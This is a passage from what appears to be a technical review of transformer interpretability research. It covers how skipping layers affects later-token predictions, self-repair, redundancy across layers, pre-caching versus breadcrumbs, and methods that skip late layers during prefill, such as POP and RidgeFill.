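A late layer has fewer ways to influence later tokens, but the layers after it may also absorb less of its influence, because there are fewer of them. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) altered internal states in ten instruction-tuned models at about 12% and 70% of their depth, for the first token only, and then let the models write 64 tokens. The text departed from the original somewhat sooner after the late interventions. The paper describes this as consistent with the remaining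 layers having less capacity for repair.

### The size of what the skip removes

Csordás and colleagues explain why late updates tend to be small relative to the residual stream. Each sublayer normalizes its input, so before training every sublayer's output has the same expected length. The stream grows as these outputs accumulate. If they point in unrelated directions, an output added to the sum of four others is about half as long as that sum, and one added to the sum of 64 others is about an eighth as long. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages large weights.

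A relatively small update makes little difference to the layers above. The Qwen 3 models fit this account. The relative size of their late updates falls less than in Llama, especially in the 14B model, and the gap in future effect between the two halves is also smaller. The two model families differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) separated the size of the removed update from the model's response to it. They skipped one layer at a time, except the first and last, in checkpoints saved during training. Each measurement covered 4,608 next-token predictions on fixed text. They repeated the main experiment on six training runs of the 12-layer Pythia-160M and compared step 14,000 with step 143,000.

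Skipping a layer changed the predictions more as training went on. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence rose from 0.072 to 0.122, and the share of positions where the most likely word changed rose from 29.0% to 36.9%. Both increased in all six runs. One possible explanation is that the model came to depend more on each layer during training.

But the layers were also adding more. The typical size of the missing update, relative to the state after the layer, grew from 0.39 to 0.59. To compare the checkpoints fairly, Tao and colleagues kept the direction of each missing update but rescaled it to a common size:

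common size = γ × the smaller of the two checkpoints' relative sizes

They did this separately for each token and layer, with γ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For example, if a layer's update had a relative size of 0.4 at the early checkpoint and 0.6 at the final one, at γ = 1 they removed the whole update from the early model but only two thirds of it from the final model. The upper layers then ran normally on the altered state.

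| Average over the tested layers | Pythia-160M, early | Pythia-160M, final | OLMo-2 7B, early | OLMo-2 7B, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative size of the missing update | 0.3946 | 0.5927 | 0.3925 | 0.3915 |
| Divergence after an ordinary skip | 0.0723 | 0.1216 | 0.0233 | 0.0180 |
| Divergence after a disturbance of matched size | 0.0290 | 0.0264 | 0.0064 | 0.0062 |

At matched disturbance size, the response in Pythia-160M fell by about 9%, while the effect of an ordinary skip rose by 68%. The response fell in five of the six runs. The trained model was less sensitive to large disturbances but slightly more sensitive to small ones. Its response rose slightly at γ = 0.25, showed no clear change at 0.5, and fell only at 0.75 and 1.

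In OLMo-2 7B, by contrast, updates stayed the same relative size between 391 billion and 3,896 billion training tokens, while the effect of an ordinary skip fell by 23% and the matched response by about 3%. These figures come from a single training run. Without a statistical adjustment for the exact size of each disturbance, the fall in the matched response could be zero.

Tao and colleagues also tried to predict the divergence on held-out text. In Pythia-160M, a layer's depth and the size of the disturbance together explained 51% of the variation in the logarithm of the divergence. Depth and how much the disturbance grew or shrank in the layers above together explained only 1.5%. The 51% is partly due to the experiment's design, since the researchers varied the sizes themselves, but it still shows that differences in size can easily be mistaken for differences between layers.

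These results do not carry over directly to future effects. Tao and colleagues skipped layers at every position, without a pivot, so their divergences mix current and future effects. They also matched update sizes between checkpoints, but a depth profile would need them matched between layers. An experimenter could combine the two designs by rescaling each layer's missing update to a common relative size at the context tokens and measuring divergence only after the pivot.

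The ordinary skip is still valid when a size-matched version is available, because it measures how much later predictions depend on the layer's actual update, while the matched version measures how sensitive the rest of the model is to changes at that depth. If a late layer changes the stream by only a few percent, its small effect on later predictions is real, and enlarging the disturbance measures the effect of a change the layer doesn't make. A low score on the ordinary skip with a normal score on the matched version would mean that later tokens can use information from that depth but this layer adds little of it.

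Even the ordinary result applies only to the stage of training at which it was measured. Tao and colleagues also followed five larger models, using up to three kinds of text for each. The ranking of layers had a median correlation of 0.91 between neighboring checkpoints but 0.68 between the first and the last. About a fifth of the layers typically accounted for two thirds of the total change. In Pythia-160M, the two layers whose removal mattered least were 5 and 7 early in training and 8 and 9 at the end, counting from zero.

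### Components that make up for the loss

Self-repair is a change in later components that makes up for part of an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that attention in later layers contributed more after an ablation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found neurons in late MLPs that counteract an earlier attention head, and do so less when that head is ablated. If later components respond this way, skipping a layer changes the predictions by less than the layer contributed.

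A later paper, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), proposes that the later component opposes the earlier one all the time, and that ablation ends this opposition. This mechanism is simpler than the one the name suggests, in which the model detects the damage and reacts. Suppose that a layer adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a neuron higher up always subtracts one third of whatever the layer added. Skipping the layer removes both the 3 and the −1, so the logit falls by 2 rather than 3, although the neuron follows the same rule in both runs. The paper tested this account in four instruction-tuned models from different families and in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small.

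*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures this opposition in GPT-2 XL, where certain heads lower the margin between the right answer and its competitor by 0.41 logits, about 9% of the margin in the intact model. Ablating the ten highest-ranked heads that retrieve the answer removed 0.32 logits of this suppression. The remaining heads, the MLPs and the final normalization can add to the repair. The drop in suppression alone hides only a modest part of what the ablated heads do, although this is one task in an old model.

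The right measure of the layer's importance depends on what it will be used for. In the example, skipping the layer lowers the logit by 2, although the layer itself writes 3. The drop of 2 is the number needed to decide whether to remove the layer, but anyone studying what the layer computes would underestimate its contribution by relying on the skip.

The amount of self-repair may not simply grow with the number of layers above. If it did, self-repair would hide more of the early layers' effects than of the late layers', so the profile would be steeper without it, and self-repair would be a poor explanation for the drop at mid-depth. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) measured self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data instead of text. The experiment skipped a whole layer and compared the loss of performance immediately afterward with the loss at the end. In TabPFN(2.5),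 some large immediate losses almost disappeared in later layers, but losses from skipping early layers typically remained. If language models behave the same way, self-repair could lower the scores of some middle layers while leaving the first ones high.

Nobody knows how much compensation happens in the middle layers of a language model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that all the compensating components found so far are in late layers, because the usual method for finding them becomes less reliable farther from the output. The standard protocol also skips the layer at the context tokens, where compensation may work differently than at the token where the model makes its prediction.

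Tao and colleagues tested whether the upper layers specifically repair the missing update when a layer is skipped. If they do, they should shrink that disturbance more than an equally large one in another direction. The researchers compared it with random directions at right angles to the missing update and with the missing update from a different token in the same text. In the final Pythia-160M models, the disturbance from the skipped layer shrank slightly more than the random ones but slightly less than those taken from other tokens. The results did not meet the criterion for targeted repair that the researchers had set in advance, at either stage of training. The test covered only three layers of a small model, and it does not rule out that upper layers shrink disturbances in general.

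Comparing the propagated and local measurements of a future effect gives some indication of repair. If skipping layer 10 has a large local effect on layer 20 but almost no propagated effect, layers 11 to 19 probably made up for most of the loss.

### Work that several layers share

Skipping one layer at a time can miss work that several layers share. Let e(i) and e(j) be the effects of skipping layers i and j separately, and e(i,j) the effect of skipping both. Their interaction is

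interaction = e(i,j) − e(i) − e(j)

Suppose two layers both write a fact needed to predict later tokens, and one copy is enough. Skipping either layer alone has no effect, but skipping both has an effect of 1, so the interaction is 1. Someone who tested only single skips might conclude that neither layer matters. The interaction can also be negative. If layer 5 writes a fact that only layer 9 uses, skipping either one might have an effect of 1, and skipping both would still have an effect of 1, so adding the single effects would count the same effect twice.

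In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) found both shared work and work that ordinary tests miss. They studied Laya, a 28-layer encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each answer option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. To test whether the model follows the name or the description, they moved each name to another option's description. One fine-tuned version of Laya then chose the option with the right name but the wrong description in 66.9% of 320 questions.

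To locate the layers responsible, Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name. Blocking it in layers 14 to 17 together lowered the share by 50.7 percentage points, to 16.2%. Among single layers, layer 16 produced the largest drop, 41.2 points, and only layers 13, 16, 17 and 20 produced drops of at least five points. No single layer matched the drop from blocking layers 14 to 17 together, which Khan and colleagues attribute to redundant reading across layers. Blocking layer 16 alone produced about four fifths of that drop, however, so the redundancy is fairly mild.

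The effect was much harder to see in individual attention heads. Ablating a single head had an effect of at most 8.8 points, and the ten most important heads together accounted for only 29% of the summed effect of all heads. Testing the heads one by one would have found no single head that explained the behavior.

On ordinary questions, where the name and description agree, blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 90.0%, and blocking attention to the descriptions lowered it to 88.4%. When the two disagreed, blocking one or the other largely determined which option the model chose. The effects on ordinary questions were small because either source could replace the other, so only questions where they disagreed showed which information the layers were using.

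Two other versions of Laya had trained on questions with randomized names and mostly followed the descriptions. One of them followed the name on only 11.2% of questions, and blocking attention to the names lowered this to 4.7%. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions, the two versions followed the names in 56% to 58% of cases. Both versions therefore still used the names, despite the small drop in the first test, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

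Khan and colleagues blocked attention links instead of skipping layers, and the encoder processes text in both directions, so the percentages can't be used to estimate the size of any future effect in a language model. But the same problem could easily arise there, since a text often gives the model several ways to reach the same prediction at later tokens. An experimenter could look for it with texts in which two clues conflict.

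Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measured interactions by intervening on pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small and subtracting the sum of the single effects from the joint effect, as in the formula above. Some differences were positive and others negative. They then compared two ways of selecting a set of components with a large joint effect on gender bias. The first ranks components by their single effects and takes the top-ranked ones. The second gives every component a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to choose the whole set together, pushing each weight toward 0 or 1.

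| Components selected | Effect on the bias score, ranked singly | Effect on the bias score, chosen together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% of heads, GPT-2 small | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 20% of heads, GPT-2 XL | 0.531 | 0.563 |
| Up to 5% of MLP neurons, GPT-2 small | 84.7 | 146.4 |
| Up to 10% of MLP neurons, GPT-2 small | 127.3 | 1,320 |

The gain from choosing components together was only a few percent for attention heads, so the effects of single heads were a good guide. The gain was large for MLP neurons, but the score exaggerates it because the score is a ratio of probabilities, which can become enormous when the denominator is close to zero. Choosing components together was not always better. With 10% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, ranking them individually gave a higher score on one of the two datasets, 0.450 against 0.366.

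In GPT-2 medium, the set of neurons chosen together contained more from the first layer, while ranking neurons individually picked more from later layers. A depth profile based on single effects may therefore misjudge which layers matter most. In this case, it would understate the importance of the first layer, not the later ones.

Whole layers can be tested more directly than heads or neurons because there are far fewer of them. In a 32-layer model, skipping each possible pair of layers in turn at the context tokens takes 496 altered runs for each text and pivot. Testing every larger group quickly becomes impractical, since there are more than 600 million ways to choose 16 layers out of 32. Experimenters can instead test neighboring layers as a group. Kapl and colleagues did something similar when they swapped the order of neighboring blocks of layers. In their ordinary 24-layer model, swapping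 single layers made little difference except near the input. Performance fell quickly as the blocks grew, and swapping blocks of eight middle layers reduced it to chance. A model's performance can thus change little after each small change and still depend on the overall order of its layers.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's freezing experiments suggest that, at least for questions about capitals, the layers in the upper half of the model were not compensating for one another at the context tokens.

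A single state can also hold several copies of the same information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction from which a linear probe reads a property, and found that a new probe trained after each deletion could still read the property about as well as before. Researchers commonly use such deletions to test whether a model needs a property, and conclude that it does not if task accuracy hardly changes. That conclusion can be wrong because the model may use another copy. In a state (y, y), for example, deleting the first entry disables a probe that reads it, but a new probe or the model can still read the second.

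Jiang then deleted one direction after another until a new probe could read little or nothing, and found that the near-zero effects of deleting a single direction had come from incomplete deletion. On two simple tasks, one of which was to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, deleting a single direction in small models removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the larger set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting a random set of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

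Skipping a layer removes everything the layer adds, so it doesn't have this exact problem. But the information may still be in the stream because a lower layer also wrote it. To apply Jiang's check here, an experimenter can skip the layer at the context tokens and train a new probe on the altered states. If the probe still finds the information, a small future effect shows that later predictions don't depend on this layer's copy, but they may still depend on the information itself.

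### Choosing a layer to edit or probe

Some researchers want to know how important a layer is so that they can decide where to edit the model. Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, such as a different city for the Space Needle. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit, even though tracing finds the states that carry the fact.

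One likely reason is that recalling a fact and overriding it are different tasks. What an edited layer adds stays in the residual stream, so an edit can succeed at any layer early enough for the new information to reach the layers that use it. The best layer to edit may not be the one that originally supplied the fact. Similarly, a small future effect in a depth profile shows that later predictions hardly depend on what the layer adds now, but not how much editing that layer could change them.

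Jiang found a similar mismatch between the layer where a probe works best and the layer where an ablation does the most damage. Jiang fine-tuned two Pythia transformers and Mamba-130M, a state-space model, to track how deeply brackets are nested. At each layer, Jiang trained a probe for the nesting depth and then deleted the probe's direction from the running model. The table counts layers from zero and gives the mean and standard deviation over four fine-tuning runs.

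| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Layer with the most costly ablation | Accuracy lost there, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

In all three models, the probe worked best several layers above the point where the ablation did the most damage. In Mamba-130M, the probe was 99.0% accurate at layer 23, yet deleting its direction there reduced performance by only 0.7 points. A property can be easy to read near the output because the lower layers have finished computing it, and deleting it there can do little damage because few layers remain to be disrupted. The runs varied so much that the exact locations are uncertain, especially in Pythia-410M, where the standard deviation is larger than the mean. The ablation also removed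 only one direction, so by Jiang's argument the drop measures how easily the model is disrupted at that layer and cannot show whether the model needs the information there.

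## Whether a layer that affects later tokens computes for them

A large future effect shows that later predictions use what a layer adds at the context tokens, but not that the layer learned to add it because it helps those predictions. Suppose a text begins "Paris is the capital of France", and at "Paris" some layer adds the information that the word names a city, which helps the model predict the next word. If a later prediction also uses this information, skipping the layer produces a future effect, though the layer might have learned to add it even if no later prediction ever used it.

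### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In 2024, Wu and colleagues named two explanations for why a state contains information that later tokens can use. In pre-caching, the model computes something at a token because it helps later predictions, even if it doesn't help the prediction at that token or makes it worse. In breadcrumbs, the model computes information for the current prediction that also happens to be useful for later ones.

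To test whether models compute at one token for the benefit of later ones, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how the prediction error would change if the weight changed slightly. Because token 50 can read the state at token 10, the error at token 50 normally affects how the model learns to process token 10. Wu and colleagues blocked the gradient between positions, a method they call myopic training. Their models still learned to read earlier states, but the error at token 50 no longer affected how they learned to process token 10. The myopia gap is the myopic model's loss minus the loss of an ordinary model.

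The first experiment used a task that requires preparation. A two-layer transformer reads random numbers and usually has to return the current one, but with probability p it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. The sine of the current number doesn't help with the current answer. An ordinary model can compute one sine at each position and add them up later, while a myopic model has to compute all ten at once. At p = 0.3, the loss divided by p was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic model. Always answering zero would give 1.26. Even at p = 0.01, when each sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, the corresponding figures were 0.096 and 1.10.

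The ordinary model also did much better at multiplication. It was right 99% of the time when multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, compared with 26% for the myopic model. Padding five-digit numbers with five extra zeros helped the ordinary model, which could presumably use the extra positions for intermediate work. The same padding lowered the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%, perhaps because longer inputs make it harder to attend to the right digits.

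The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. The table gives the results for models with GPT-2 small's design, trained from scratch on 64-token sequences.

| Model | Loss on held-out text |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for current predictions, reading the ordinary model's frozen states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model keeps 94% of that improvement. This favors the breadcrumbs explanation, although some of the improvement may come from the words themselves, which the embeddings encode before the first layer. The third row shows how much helping later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss at the current token. A model that can ignore later tokens has a loss only 0.02 lower.

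Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The myopia gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward, so they concluded that pre-caching matters more in larger models. The fine-tuning started from finished checkpoints trained with full gradients, which makes the gaps hard to compare with GPT-2's. The largest model is also small by current standards.

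A model could do a lot of pre-caching and still have a small myopia gap, because the gap is how much ignoring later tokens worsens later predictions minus how much it improves current ones. If later predictions got worse by 0.62 and current ones improved by 0.50, the gap would be 0.12, the same as in GPT-2. The improvement of only 0.02 in the third row is evidence against such a large trade-off in that model.

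More recent evidence suggests that the two uses of a state, predicting the next token and informing later predictions, compete. In the design by Monea and colleagues, where an extra token makes the prediction, the input tokens' states became more important to later predictions. Restricting the model to the lasting entries of the most recent 64 tokens raised its loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as it did in a control that had the same extra step but no separation. This suggests that an ordinary state is a compromise between the two uses, though separating them lowered the loss only slightly.

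### Weights that work at every position

There is another possible origin for a useful state. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so something it learns because it helps at one token will also run at tokens where it doesn't help. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. For any one state, they split the training gradient into three parts:

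- The direct part comes from the error in the state's own next-token prediction and passes through the state.
- The pre-cached part comes from errors at later positions and also passes through the state.
- The shared part reaches the weights by routes that avoid this state altogether.

The three parts add up to the whole gradient. The researchers compute them by repeating the gradient calculation while treating the state as a constant. The gradient that remains is the shared part. The rest is direct or pre-cached, depending on which prediction's error it came from.

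They tested the split on two toy tasks with a three-token vocabulary. Both begin with ten random tokens. In Majority, the model must then repeat the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, it must repeat the token that most often followed "A". The natural solution to Conditioned Majority uses two layers. At each token, the first layer stores whether the preceding token was "A", and the second layer later retrieves this information. The information can't improve any prediction during the random part, so storing it there has no immediate benefit.

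The researchers blocked the pre-cached part with myopic training. To limit sharing, they gave the model separate weights for the positions before and after the switch. The table shows accuracy on the first answer token, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Separate weights | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic with separate weights | 96% | 76% |

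Only Conditioned Majority needed pre-caching. During the random part of both tasks, probes found the relevant information least reliably when the researchers removed both sources, and restoring either one helped. Sharing can therefore also put information into states where it has no immediate use. But sharing isn't always needed, since in Conditioned Majority probes did better on the model with separate weights than on the ordinary one.

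To see where a feature in a normally trained model came from, Rofin and colleagues trained the model twice in exactly the same way. The first run gave them the final model and a probe direction for the feature. In the second run, they measured how far each part of every update moved the feature toward its final value.

They applied this to a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents even the squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately. For these squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7 to 2.7. The intervals were 0.6 to 3.1 for the pre-cached influence and 2.9 to 9.9 for the shared one. Shared weights therefore probably accounted for most of the influence that led this model to represent squares with no immediate use. The result comes from a single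 model and 16 of the 64 squares.

They also trained four-layer language models on simple children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a gap six times as large as GPT-2's, even though these models are far smaller. Pre-caching therefore doesn't depend only on model size, and the type of text and number of layers may also matter. Features for parts of speech and grammatical relations came mainly from the direct part. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more than the direct part to a feature that tracked a token's position in the story.

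### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model to trace its gradients takes too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues looked for an estimate that needs only the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder to obtain 16,384 features from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took texts that activate it strongly, set the feature to zero at the token where it was most active, and compared the model's predictions with and without it over the next ten tokens. After dropping features with little effect anywhere, they had 14,565 left.

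Let d(j) be the KL divergence from the intact to the altered prediction of token j. If the feature is removed at position i, its score is

Q(w) = [d(i+2) + d(i+3) + …] / d(i+1)

Here w is the feature's direction in the residual stream. The numerator is the sum of the effects on later predictions, and the denominator is the effect on the immediate one. If removing a feature changes the immediate prediction by 0.20 nats and the next three by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, Q(w) is 0.5. Because the numerator sums over many predictions, a score of 1 means that the average later effect is much smaller than the immediate one.

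Under certain assumptions, Q(w) approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. Both parts of the gradient reach the weights through the same state, so the part from the state to the weights cancels in the ratio. The ratio then compares how strongly the state affects later errors with how strongly it affects the immediate one. One assumption is that the intact model's predictions match the true probabilities, in which case the average increase in error equals the KL divergence. The approximation also assumes a small change, but zeroing a feature where it is most active can be a large change. It only describes training near the finished model, so it can't show what originally caused the feature to appear.

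The table gives examples from the two ends of the range, with shortened versions of their automatically generated descriptions.

| Q(w) | What the feature responds to |
| --- | --- |
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| 0.006 | French pronouns |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
| 757 | Colons and other punctuation |
| 1,854 | Software licenses and usage rights |
| 3,309 | Code structure and control flow |
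| 13,711 | Class and method definitions in programs |

Some of these make intuitive sense, because "an" restricts little beyond the next word, while a class definition matters for many lines of code. Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both ends of the Q(w) range. The logarithm of Q(w) had a standard deviation of 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the rest. Strengthening high-scoring features also made the model write more code and punctuation, but strengthening low-scoring ones did not.

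Some features with very high scores may do more for the current token than those scores indicate. In code, the next token is often nearly certain, so the score's denominator, the change in the immediate prediction, can be close to zero even if removing the feature shifts the immediate logits considerably. For example, a feature that changes the immediate prediction by 0.00001 nats and later ones by a total of 0.14 nats would score 14,000.

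### Decoding later tokens from a state

Researchers have also looked for information about later tokens inside a state. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) moved single states from GPT-J-6B into an unrelated text, after a short prompt trained for the purpose. Given a state from the middle layers and the actual next token, the model reproduced its original prediction of the token after that more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for word-pair frequencies alone. This shows that the state contains the information, but the model can also get it from elsewhere in the original text. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in New", the model can predict "York" by reading the name of the arena again.

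Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the information that probes can decode from their states. They had models complete rhyming couplets and found that probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested. They then replaced the state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Gemma's state at the line break is a good candidate for pre-caching, since the rhyme comes about eight tokens later, but it might also help determine how the line begins.

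Information about a later word can help a model predict the next token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that some Qwen-3 models have features for a coming word, such as "accountant", that make them write "an" instead of "a". The breadcrumbs hypothesis could therefore explain such a feature, even though it represents a later word.

A model can also prepare for later tokens without predicting them. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from Gemma's states, and found that features with high Q(w) contributed less to these maps than features with low Q(w). They take this as strong evidence that such predictions come from breadcrumbs. For example, a feature that records an open bracket could matter a great deal later without containing information about the words in between.

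### From features to layers

A layer writes many features at once, so its future effect can mix all three origins. An experimenter could compute a version of Q(w) for a whole layer by skipping it at one context token and dividing the later effects by the immediate effect. In the three-layer toy model, the changes in the final states give ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0. These ratios would be the same however the layers had learned their updates. A high ratio makes pre-caching more plausible but can't distinguish it from sharing.

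We can learn more about whether a layer prepares for later tokens from a small future effect than from a large one. Errors at later tokens can shape what a layer adds at a context token only through later tokens' use of that output or through the shared weights. For the last layer, the pre-cached part of the gradient through its output is exactly zero. For other late layers, a small effect suggests that the pre-cached part is weak near the end of training, unless redundancy or cancellation hides the effect. This fits the view of Csordás and colleagues that late layers do not compute intermediate results for later tokens.

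Determining whether early layers, which have large future effects, compute for later tokens requires a training experiment. Researchers could train an ordinary and a myopic model on the same data and measure each model's depth profile. If the early layers had equally large effects in both, breadcrumbs and sharing would be enough to explain them. If the effects were much smaller in the myopic model, pre-caching would be the likely reason, although separately trained models may also differ in which layers perform which computations.

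## What happens when late layers are skipped for the whole prompt

During prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt and fills its KV cache. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache for each new token. If late layers have little effect on later tokens, a model should be able to skip them during prefill and use all its layers only for decoding. This would also save time. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) reports that prefill took 128 seconds for a 120,000-token prompt with the open model Qwen3.8-27B on one A100 graphics processor.

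Skipping late layers for the whole prompt is a harder test of a depth profile than skipping one layer at a time. Like freezing, it removes ten or more layers together, so those layers can't compensate for one another. The model also generates its own answer without teacher forcing, so an early mistake stays in the text and can spoil the rest of the answer.

The test is more lenient in one respect, since a changed prediction counts only if it makes the answer worse. It also skips late layers only for the prompt. Every token of the answer still passes through all the layers, so the test can't show whether the end of an answer depends on what late layers computed at its beginning.

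### How POP splits the work

He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *POP*, began by estimating how much each layer matters in each stage. They multiplied everything a layer adds by a number g, which they call a virtual gate. At g = 1 the layer works as usual, and at g = 0 it contributes nothing. Removing each layer in turn would take one run per layer, so they estimated the result from the derivatives of the loss at g = 1:

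change in loss ≈ −(first derivative) + ½ × (second derivative)

If the model generates the answers itself by random sampling, the first derivative averages to zero, and the average second derivative equals the average square of the first. Leaving out the constant ½, the score is

importance = average of (∂loss/∂g)²

which needs only one forward and one backward pass per example. Each layer has two gates, one for all prompt tokens except the last and one for everything after them. The prefill score is therefore close to a future effect with the pivot at the second-to-last prompt token. Half of it is the usual small-change approximation to the KL divergence between whole answers. Removing a layer is not a small change, though, so the scores are rough.

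In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, the prefill scores were moderate in the first layers, declined through the middle layers and were close to zero in the last layers. The decoding scores generally rose with depth and were highest in the last layers. The last layer's prefill score must be zero, for the same reason as in the standard protocol, and this accounts for part of the prefill decline.

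POP then works as follows:

1. Run every prompt token except the last through the lower two thirds of the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are 22 of 32.
2. For each omitted layer, compute keys and values with that layer's own weights, from the state that left the last layer that ran. This takes less than 5% of the computation of a full layer.
3. Run the last prompt token through all the layers.
4. Generate the answer at full depth.

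The second step is Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's freezing experiment, applied only to the prompt. The third is necessary because the model predicts the answer's first token at the last prompt token, which requires the late layers. When He and colleagues skipped the late layers there too, Qwen3-VL's score on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, fell from 63.1 to 11.5. Its GSM8K score fell only from 80.2% to 77.3%. HotpotQA answers are short, so a wrong first token probably does more harm there than in a long worked solution.

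### What POP loses

The table compares POP with the intact models. It also includes ShortGPT, an older method that here removes a quarter of Llama's layers for every token, including the answer's tokens.

| Task | Llama, intact | Llama, POP | Llama, ShortGPT | Qwen3-VL, intact | Qwen3-VL, POP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 68.3 | 67.4 | 65.8 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.5 | 78.3 | 61.9 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
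| GSM8K (math) | 79.7 | 77.3 | 0.4 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.3 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 89.6 |
| MultiFieldQA (one document) | 54.6 | 52.9 | 6.8 | 53.5 | 52.3 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 55.7 | 53.5 | 3.8 | 65.5 | 63.1 |

POP omits more layers than ShortGPT but loses at most four points on any of these tasks, while ShortGPT makes the model useless at writing answers. The methods choose layers differently, so the comparison is not exact, but it strongly suggests that a model can need its late layers for the tokens it generates but not for most of the prompt.

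POP's performance depends heavily on which layers it omits. When He and colleagues omitted the first third of Qwen3-VL's layers instead of late ones, GSM8K accuracy dropped to 0.15% and the HotpotQA score to zero. Omitting every third layer gave 56.5% on GSM8K and 6.8 on HotpotQA. These results agree with the depth profiles, in which early layers have the largest future effects.

In another control, He and colleagues omitted the last third but stored no keys and values for it, so the late layers could read nothing of the prompt except its last token. GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1% and the HotpotQA score to 1.2. The late layers of this model therefore do need something to read at the prompt tokens, but they can manage with states that are up to 12 layers old. (Some of the collapse may come from the loss of the attention sink.)

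The results get worse as the omitted share grows, and HotpotQA suffers first.

| Share of Qwen3-VL's layers omitted | Prefill speed-up | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00× | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 25% | 1.25× | 82.3 | 65.8 |
| 33% | 1.37× | 80.2 | 63.1 |
| 40% | 1.46× | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| 50% | 1.67× | 78.5 | 34.7 |
| 60% | 1.96× | 38.5 | 5.5 |

GSM8K problems are short, and the model does much of the reasoning while writing the solution with all its layers. It can do less of this in HotpotQA, where it has to find and connect facts in a long prompt and then give a short answer. A math benchmark, like the one used for most depth profiles, may therefore understate how much layers around the middle matter for processing the context.

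With prompts of about 2,000 tokens, POP produced the first token 1.36 times faster in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.37 times faster in Gemma-3-12B. With 32-token prompts, the speedups fell to 1.22 and 1.02 times, because the software still has to load every layer's weights for the last prompt token.

He and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the altered and intact states. In the last third of Qwen3-VL, it fell to 0.71 for the prompt states and to as low as 0.46 for their value vectors. During decoding, however, the similarity of the attention outputs stayed above 0.96. They suggest that averaging over many tokens cancels the errors. Another possible reason is that part of the attention output comes from the last prompt token and the answer itself, which went through all the layers.

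### Predicting the missing states

In POP, a layer near the top receives states in a form that it never met in training. RidgeFill instead predicts the input that each omitted layer would have received. Johnston and Smith ran the intact model over calibration documents, about 840,000 tokens for most models, and fitted one linear map for each omitted layer l:

predicted input of layer l = A(l) × (state entering the first omitted layer) + b(l)

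The method fits A(l) by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in A(l). Ridge regression has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient descent and does not change the model's weights. Each skipped layer computes its keys and values from its predicted input. The last few thousand prompt tokens, usually 4,096, still go through every layer.

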